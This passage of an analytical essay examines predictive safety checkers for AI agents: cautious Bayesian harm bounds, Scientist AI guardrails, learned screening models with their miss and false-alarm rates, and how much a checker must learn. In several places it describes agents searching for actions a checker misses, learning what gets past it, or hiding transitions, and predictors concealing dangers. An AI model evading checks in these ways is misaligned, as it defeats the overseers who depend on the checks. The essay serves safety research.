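An agent's observations are usually dependent, because each action affects what it observes next. The posterior of τ* may then never become the highest. But for any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that it never falls below δ times its prior. The checker can therefore rank the hypotheses by posterior and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. Call the hypotheses it keeps at time *t* the set *K*ₜ. If α is less than δP(τ*), then with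 probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

P(*H*ₜ = 1 | *x*ₜ, τ*, *D*ₜ) ≤ the largest P(*H*ₜ = 1 | *x*ₜ, τ, *D*ₜ) for any τ in *K*ₜ,

where *H*ₜ, *x*ₜ and *D*ₜ are the harm, the context and the data at time *t*.

The guarantee holds "for all actions", which matters for an agent that searches, like the one that sold insurance. The agent can try a million actions without weakening the guarantee, because τ* is in the set for every one of them.

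### Restarting a vaccine fridge

Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's equipment proposes to restart the controller of a vaccine fridge. This could spoil the vaccines, and the hospital allows at most a 2 per cent risk of that harm. Three hypotheses started with equal priors.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller restarts within a minute | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
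| The controller restarts slowly | 0.06 | 1% | 0.0006 |
| The controller loses its temperature setting | 0.04 | 40% | 0.0160 |

The products add up to 0.0175, so the average chance of harm is 1.75 per cent and a checker that uses the average allows the restart. The third hypothesis has the largest product, so the rule for independent data gives 40 per cent and blocks the restart.

Suppose the data are dependent and the hospital wants the guarantee to hold with probability 90 per cent, so δ is 0.1. Each prior is one third, so α has to be below 0.033. With α at 0.03, the third hypothesis stays in the set and the checker blocks the restart. Raising α to 0.05 removes that hypothesis, which leaves 1 per cent as the highest prediction, so the restart goes ahead. But the theorem can then guarantee the bound only with a probability below 85 per cent.

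Using the average is defensible, because if the posteriors are reasonable and the hospital makes many unrelated decisions like this one, about 1.75 per cent of them will go wrong. The cautious rule is for people who can't accept a possible 40 per cent risk, even if that figure is probably wrong. It also shows which disagreement to settle, and the hospital could settle this one by restarting the controller while the fridge is empty.

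### What the hypotheses have to get right

The three hypotheses can disagree about the electricity bill or the noise of the compressor without affecting the check. No one has to work out what would happen if the agent defrosted the fridge unless it proposes to. Bengio and colleagues check actions as they come up because the number of possible inputs is astronomical, while checking whether one particular answer is safe is more likely to be tractable. The agent can still propose anything, so this approach doesn't narrow its abilities the way ARIA's choice of domains did.

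Learning the posteriors is more demanding because it uses all the observations. A hypothesis that is right about the temperature setting but wrong about electricity bills loses weight each time a bill arrives. The theorems also assume that the list of hypotheses includes a correct model, one that gives the correct probabilities for everything the system observes, though nobody needs to know which one it is. This is a large part of what a checker would need according to the collapse argument, and Bengio and colleagues list removing the requirement as an open problem.

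The inequality itself needs only one hypothesis in the set that assigns harm at least its true probability. But if nobody had thought that the controller might lose its setting, the highest prediction would be 1 per cent, and the checker would allow the restart.

More data doesn't necessarily help if the true hypothesis isn't among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only hypotheses are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings between the two hypotheses for ever, coming close to certainty in each.

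Data also can't distinguish between hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far. Under one hypothesis, harm might mean spoiled vaccines, and under another, a thermometer log that shows spoiled vaccines. Both fit the data equally well as long as the thermometer works. The cautious rule can keep both, so the checker can block the first attempt to tamper with the thermometer if tampering counts as harm under the spoiled-vaccine hypothesis. A checker that had settled on the log hypothesis would not block that attempt.

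### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a "bandit", a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payouts. Theirs had 10 levers, each with a random selection from 10 possible features. A hidden list of 10 zeros and ones determined which features paid, and the reward also varied randomly with each pull. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a hypothesis with the same prior probability. The bandit exploded if a reward was above a threshold, set at about the average payout expected from the best lever. This imitated cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

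The agent favoured levers with high expected rewards. An episode ended after 25 pulls, after an explosion, or when the checker rejected all 10 levers. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared the cautious rules with two others, one that used the average over the hypotheses and one that used the true list, which was unavailable to the other rules.

Even the cheating checker had many explosions when it allowed a risk of 10 per cent per pull, because 25 pulls at 10 per cent each give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. With a low enough limit it had almost none, and the averaging rule had none. The results of the rule for dependent data varied greatly with α. When α was close to 0, the rule rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about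 as well as the averaging rule, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

These results don't show a clear advantage for the cautious rule over the average. With equal priors on 1,024 hypotheses, a 90 per cent guarantee requires α below about 0.0001, and the rule rejects more actions as α gets smaller. In a separate test without a checker, a large α usually led to underestimates of the risk for levers with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion. The true list was always one of the 1,024 hypotheses, so the experiment didn't test the most demanding assumption.

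### Caution over a million hypotheses

The forum critic who had argued with Skalse about intermediate variables raised a similar problem. The critic asked how a checker that is conservative over a million models would ever allow anything. For almost any action, at least one of those models will probably predict a disaster.

Skalse replied that people can be sure of part of a hypothesis without being sure of the whole. If you pick a building at random, you might give any particular floor plan a chance of less than one in a million but still be almost certain that the building has a door.

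This is true, but it doesn't by itself make the cautious rule usable. Suppose there are a million equally likely floor plans and 20 of them have no door. For a 90 per cent guarantee, α has to be below one in 10 million, so the checker keeps every plan and has to allow for a building without a door. If the plans are instead grouped into two hypotheses, "has a door" and "has no door", the first starts with a probability of 99.998 per cent. When the building has a door, α can be as high as 0.09, and the checker can ignore the second hypothesis. Grouping the plans makes the rule usable, but the checker then misses the rare building that has no door.

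In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen study hypotheses that cover only part of the world. Ordinary Bayesian learning requires each hypothesis to predict everything, but these partial models can abstain. A weather model, for example, makes predictions only when the next observation is about the weather. Burgess proved that if the set of hypotheses contains an accurate partial model, the combined predictions become accurate whenever that model makes predictions. Burgess and Cohen also report a version of the harm bound that holds at those times. It requires a much weaker assumption than that the set contains a true model of the whole world.

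This fits the narrowing reply well, because a correct model of fridges no longer loses weight over electricity bills. But a model has to be active when the danger arises. If restarting the controller also unlocks the fridge door, the fridge model may make no prediction about it, and a checker would have to treat the missing prediction as a reason to block the action. Burgess and Cohen were still trying to show that the bound gets close to the true risk, which matters because a bound that stays far above it would block safe actions.

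### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories about the world, and another uses them to answer questions. One use would be as a guardrail that calculates the probability of various harms from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

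*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* favours simple theories that fit the data. This preference for simplicity can make the cautious rule harder to use. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a true theory 20 bits longer than the simplest one starts with about a millionth of the simplest one's prior, and α has to be correspondingly small.

A predictor could also detect a danger and not report it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this through training. The predictor learns from statements such as "the manufacturer wrote that the fridge is safe", so it can learn that a claim was made without treating the claim as true. Training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions. To cause a serious disaster, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated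 way across many questions, or by a very large amount. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They argue that both are small, but they have not measured either for a real system.

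The guardrail compares the probability of harm if the AI acts with the probability if it abstains, which is one way to deal with the dam keeper who might open the gate anyway. If the chance of a flood is 1 per cent when the AI says nothing and 10 per cent when it sends a message, the message multiplies the odds by 11. But the predictor is trained to match the posterior average, like the 1.75 per cent for the fridge, so an unlikely hypothesis affects the estimate only in proportion to its weight. The proof also doesn't cover unintentional errors. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't establish whether the data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

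Other proposals also differ in whether they use averages or worst cases. The rule in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) limits the average loss and the average probability of serious harm, and lets the agent gather more information before acting when that is worthwhile. *CIVeX* (2026) allows an action only if it passes under every candidate causal diagram, and assumes that one of them is correct.

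*CORA* (2026) uses labelled examples, and no hypotheses about the world, to set a threshold on a risk score. The threshold limits how often, on average, an action is both harmful and allowed. A limit of 1 per cent, for example, requires at least 99 examples. The guarantee assumes that future actions resemble the examples, and an agent that learns what gets past the checker would break that assumption.

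### Learned models that screen computer use

Researchers have also built predictive checkers for agents that operate computers and phones. Most use a single learned model, without a bound that covers competing hypotheses. In *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts the next screen and the longer-term effects of each action, and lists any safety policies the action would break. For example, an agent might change the computer's own version of Python to get a project running and break other software that depends on it. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and tries again.

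With this checker, the share of tasks in which an agent followed the policies rose from 87.0 to 99.0 per cent on one benchmark and from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent on another. The agent also completed more tasks. The checker labelled 90.6 per cent of individual steps correctly and raised false alarms on 4.5 per cent of safe steps. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of unsafe steps it missed, and this can't be calculated from those two figures without knowing how many steps were unsafe. The checker would have missed about 14 per cent of unsafe steps if they made up half of all steps, and more than half of them if they made up a tenth.

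*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for phone agents that describes the next screen in words and judges whether the action is safe. It missed 21 of 102 unsafe cases and raised false alarms on 41 of 102 safe ones. The paper also tests a model that other researchers had trained only to predict screens. That model predicted screens slightly better than the general model it was built from, but caught 51 per cent of the unsafe cases, while the general model caught 64 per cent. This supports the adequacy-for-purpose view, since better screen prediction came with worse detection of danger.

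*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to keep a running summary of what an agent has done and to predict danger from that summary, without describing future screens. The paper compares this model with SafePred on four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of unsafe runs each checker missed and the percentage of safe runs it wrongly flagged.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: missed | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: missed | SafePred: false alarms |
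|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 3.7 | 3.7 | 63.0 | 44.4 |
| AgentDojo | 23.1 | 29.4 | 66.5 | 5.1 |
| ASB | 25.8 | 13.6 | 62.5 | 1.2 |
| ASSE-Security | 22.8 | 9.8 | 85.3 | 30.8 |

DreamGuard did far better on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied its training data, than on the others, where it missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs. SafePred's results are much worse than its original scores suggest. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Lin and colleagues were testing a competitor and the original scores measured how agents behaved with the checker's advice. But none of these miss rates would be acceptable against an agent that searches for actions the checker misses.

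Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether predictions improve an agent's behaviour. When a checker could block actions in digital office tasks, safety scores rose for all four agents tested, but three completed less of their work. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose for one agent and fell for the other three. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) in the office tasks and three times as many in the household ones. The predictions often had high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions, especially several steps ahead.

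Safety scores can also mislead. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the checker's predictions for one agent, so that it blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100. The task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7, and an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule.

Another test replaced the predictions with real results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions, and the agent still broke rules later in some tasks. Knowing exactly what one action does is not enough if the danger comes from what the agent does afterwards. A bound on each action's probability of harm covers that danger only if the hypotheses used to calculate it also predict the agent's later actions.

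## How much must be learned to answer one question or every question

An agent that succeeds at many difficult tasks must have learned a lot about the world. The forum critic thought that a checker's world model would have to be as smart as the agent. A recent theorem seems to support this, but it is about agents that pursue many goals, and a checker may have only one safety predicate. Other researchers have worked out how much data it takes to answer one question or every question, and their results partly count against the narrowing reply.

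### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities. It also assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

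A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall below that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal of depth *n* or less.

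Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can see which actions the agent picks for different goals can then calculate an estimate *p̂* with

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error is still at most 0.07 at depth 1,001, so even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best agent on long tasks must have learned a fairly accurate model.

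The proof works by giving the agent a choice. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30 per cent of the time. The agent turns left or right, then presses the button 20 times. If it turned left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and if it turned right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The chance of at most 5 openings is 42 per cent, and the chance of at most 6 is 61 per cent, so a perfect agent turns right when *k* is 5 and left when *k* is 6. An observer can use this switch to estimate the probability as (6 − ½)/20, or 0.275. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3 might already switch at 5, which gives an estimate of 0.225. The estimate becomes finer if the agent presses the button more times.

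The proof needs only about 20 of these either-or goals for the door, far fewer than all the goals of that depth, but it needs a similar set for every other transition. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. The goals are diverse enough because together they test every combination.

### Rare events and single steps

The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action causes an explosion one time in a thousand, the permitted error at depth 1,001 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0015, which is larger than the explosion's probability of 0.001. The agent could treat the explosion as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

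Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can choose perfectly for every goal it must reach in the next step without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A checker usually needs more, even when it looks only one step ahead. For example, to block every action with more than a 2 per cent risk of harm, it needs some idea of how large each risk is.

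In an experiment, models were recovered from agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had explored it at random for 500 to 10,000 steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped most with the experienced agents, since no set of questions can reveal what an agent never learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average.

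### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026, funded by ARIA) extends it to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to decide between turning left and turning right does at least half as well as the best agent, whatever the door's probability, so its choices give no information about that probability.

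The extension also covers agents that can't fully see which state they are in. Surprisingly, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, and that the agent can achieve them by moving at random after its first choice, though it may never find out that it succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and all states looked the same, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know the probabilities.

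A further result needs only goals with two alternatives, whereas the original proof used goals with an enormous number of alternatives. This extends the theorem to less general agents, but the goals must still cover every transition. With two-alternative goals, the error shrinks roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

Real agents are probably good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that if an agent chooses actions from the current state alone and is less than optimal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds at every goal depth. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best one to complete each subgoal is less than 1 per cent as likely to complete 500 in a row.

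They therefore test transitions one at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices determine that probability to within

(1/(1 − 2δ)) × (1/(2(*n* + 1)) + δ*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *n* is now the number of attempts and δ is below one half. With 100 attempts, a failure rate of 0.05 and *p* = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.02. The agent can be completely wrong about transitions that its tasks don't depend on. So even a very capable agent may not have a correct model of the whole world, which weakens the idea that its checker needs one.

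### Does the checker have to match the agent?

The argument for matching would go like this.

1. An agent that achieves a wide range of goals has learned an accurate model of its environment.
2. A checker has to predict what the agent's actions will lead to.
3. So the checker needs a model at least as accurate as the agent's.

The theorem supports step 1, but step 3 doesn't follow. The agent has to know about every transition because its goals depend on all of them, whereas a checker with one predicate doesn't have those goals.

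The proof would apply to a checker under two further assumptions. The first is that the agent offers two plans that both involve pressing the button 20 times, where one causes a violation if the door opens more than *k* times and the other if it opens at most *k* times. The second is that the checker has to approve one of them, and its choice has to be nearly as safe as the better plan. The checker is then in the same position as the agent in the proof, and an observer could work out the probability that the door opens from the checker's approvals. If the agent could offer such plans for every transition, the checker would need an accurate model of every transition.

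An open-ended agent could plausibly offer such plans, because it can attach a trigger to almost anything it can observe. But a checker doesn't usually have to approve either plan. When *k* is 5, one plan has a 58 per cent chance of causing a violation and the other 42 per cent, so any sensible checker would refuse both.

Suppose the checker allows a risk of at most 1 per cent. If the door's true probability of opening is 30 per cent, the plan that fails when the door opens too often is acceptable when *k* is at least 11. A checker given only an upper bound of 40 per cent on that probability would approve the plan only when *k* is at least 13. It would therefore raise false alarms at 11 and 12, but miss no violations.

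An agent that knows more than the checker is dangerous when the checker's model underestimates the risk. If the checker wrongly assumes that the door opens at most 20 per cent of the time, it approves the plan when *k* is 8, although the real risk is 11 per cent. An agent that knows the true probability could look for such cases. The argument for matching is therefore much stronger when the checker relies on a best guess than when it relies on a sound over-approximation. But nobody has a useful over-approximation of something like human psychology, so a best guess may be the only option there.

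Giving the checker the same model as the agent might not be enough either. The agent in the theorem could ignore a one-in-a-thousand explosion, and the checker would then ignore it too. Richens and colleagues point out that agents may become capable faster than people can learn to model the environments they work in, and suggest extracting the model from the agent. That could save a lot of work, but the recovered model might leave out the rare disasters that a checker most needs to know about. An agent could also deliberately pick the wrong option for some goals. The theorem wouldn't apply to those goals, and the recovered model could be wrong about the transitions the agent wanted to hide.

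### The cost of being ready for any question

Even if a checker needs less knowledge than the agent, someone has to collect the data for its model. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied how much data it takes to prepare for any objective. An agent first explores without being told its objective. It is then given a reward function, which could be any function, and has to find a nearly optimal policy using only the data it has already collected.

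Let *S* be the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in each attempt and ε the permitted shortfall in total reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of attempts needed is

- *SAH*²/ε² for one objective known in advance
- at least *S*²*AH*²/ε² for any objective chosen later.

Learning enough for any objective therefore takes *S* times as many attempts as learning enough for one. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, the formulas give 10 million attempts for one objective and 1 billion for any objective. The original algorithm needed more attempts than this for long tasks, but later researchers reduced its dependence on *H* to *H*², as in these formulas.

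The extra factor arises because the agent has to learn a whole distribution. In Jin and colleagues' example, each action can lead to many final states with nearly equal probabilities. For a single objective, the agent only needs to learn the average reward of each action, but to be ready for any set of rewards on the final states, it has to learn nearly the whole list of probabilities for each action. This is the same difference as between one function and every function in the work on value equivalence.

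A world with a hundred states is very small. Seven yes-or-no features give 128 states, and each further feature doubles the number. Twenty features give about a million states, so preparing for any objective takes about a million times as much learning as preparing for one. Even the smaller figure grows with the number of states, so nobody could use either formula directly for an open-ended agent.

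Models with more structure can require much less data. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2020) describes a method for worlds where transitions and rewards are both linear in a limited number of features. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of features and steps, not on the number of states. But if only the values under the best policy are linear in the features, preparing for any objective can take exponentially more data.

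Even preparing for any objective doesn't require a correct model of every state. Jin and colleagues let the model be wrong about states that no policy is likely to reach. In the example with 100 states, these are the states that the agent has at most a 5 in a million chance of reaching, whatever policy it follows. Such states hardly affect the average reward, because each reward is between 0 and 1. A catastrophe may be too serious to ignore even when it is that unlikely, so a safety check would need a much smaller ε, and the amount of exploration needed grows with 1/ε².

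### One question about every policy

An agent with one objective only has to find one good policy, but a checker has to judge whatever policy the agent proposes. So although one objective requires much less learning than all of them, the comparison so far may favour the narrowing reply less than it seems to.

Yin and Wang (2021) studied this harder task for agents that learn from existing records in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They write *d* for the average frequency of the rarest combination of state and action in the records.

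| Task | Attempts needed, apart from constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Find a nearly optimal policy for one known reward | *H*²/(*d*ε²) |
| Do the same for *K* known rewards | *H*² log *K*/(*d*ε²) |
| Be ready for any reward | *H*²*S*/(*d*ε²) |
| Evaluate every policy accurately for one known reward | at least *H*²*S*/(*d*ε²) |

The last two rows have the same rate. So a checker that must accurately predict the chance of one kind of violation for every policy needs at least about as much data as a planner that must be ready for any reward. If the records evenly cover the world of 100 states and 10 actions, *d* is one in a thousand, and it again takes 10 million attempts to find one good policy and 1 billion to evaluate every policy.

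Different plans make the same predicate depend on different features of the world, as with the valve and the lamp, so the model has to be right about a different average for each plan. Here this is true whether the predictions are exact or approximate.

Adding more predicates takes little extra data compared with judging every policy. Twenty known objectives multiply the data needed to find good policies by only about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. People who write safety predicates can therefore use a fairly long list, as long as they write it in advance and need only a good policy for each one.

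The result is limited in ways that support the narrowing reply. It concerns the hardest environments, and it covers only methods that first estimate a model of the transitions. Yin and Wang also count it as an error if a method rates a safe policy as dangerous. A checker that is allowed to raise false alarms doesn't need that accuracy, so their lower bound doesn't apply to it.

### Permitting only what the records support

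A checker can often use records of what people or machines have already done. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that these records are especially useful when the environment includes patients, students or customers, who are hard to simulate and could be harmed by experiments.

The records don't have to include every sequence of actions. Two buttons and 20 presses allow about a million sequences, so a method that only looks for matching sequences needs an enormous number of records. But if the machine returns to the same state after every press, a moderate number of presses of each button is enough to predict them all. This makes it much easier to cover everything an agent might do, but it depends on the model's states including everything that affects what happens next, which is much harder to ensure outside a simple machine.

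The records do have to cover individual actions, and how many actions they must cover depends on how a planner uses its estimates. Suppose a company has two ways to clean a tank. Workers have used the first method 10,000 times, and 98 per cent of the cleanings were safe. They have used the second method 4 times, and all 4 cleanings were safe. A planner that chooses by the observed safety rate picks the method with 4 trials.

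After *n* trials, each observed rate has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within √(ln 40/(2*n*)) of the true rate, by a standard formula that Jiang and Xie use. That margin is 1.4 percentage points for the common method and 68 for the rare one. A pessimistic planner compares the lowest plausible rates, 96.6 per cent and 32 per cent, and picks the common method without needing to find out whether the rare one is dangerous.

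The general argument is short. Let *J*(π) be the true score of a policy π, *Ĵ*(π) its estimated score and *b*(π) a limit on the error of the estimate. A planner that picks the highest estimate can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the largest error for any policy. This planner is likely to pick a policy that the estimates overrate, so it needs good data on all of them. A pessimistic planner instead picks the policy π̂ with the highest value of *Ĵ* − *b*. For every other policy π,

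*J*(π̂) ≥ *Ĵ*(π̂) − *b*(π̂) ≥ *Ĵ*(π) − *b*(π) ≥ *J*(π) − 2*b*(π).

The planner therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the records cover well. Poor data on other policies can't weaken this guarantee. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) points out that many earlier results required records of the whole range of states and actions.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that in certain linear environments no method can do better than pessimism with the same records, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. But pessimism isn't always the only good choice. According to *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, several other rules do equally well by the usual worst-case standard. Those results are about getting a high score. Avoiding missed violations is a separate reason to be pessimistic, because the planner's lowest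 plausible score is almost certainly not an overestimate.

A checker can use the same idea by passing a policy only if the lowest plausible chance of staying safe is high enough. It then needs good data about the actions it permits, and can block the rest without predicting their effects. The cautious rule for Bayesian hypotheses works similarly, but uses a set of theories instead of a margin of error.

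The guarantee requires *b* to be a true limit for every policy, including those with hardly any data. The checker must detect that an action is unfamiliar, even if it can't predict what the action does. If the records describe dry roads and the road is now icy, the estimated margin of error may be too small. The data must also cover the states an action leads to and what the agent might do there, unless the checker can safely stop the agent at the next step.

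For an open-ended agent, the main problem with a pessimistic checker is the number of false alarms. A haulage company might have records of millions of ordinary bookings, which the checker could use to pass most of an agent's bookings. But if the agent then writes to a driver for the first time, the checker has to block the message, even if it only says that the warehouse is closed on Monday. Somebody would have to collect data on such messages before the checker could pass any, and the agent can probably think of new kinds of action faster than people can safely test them.
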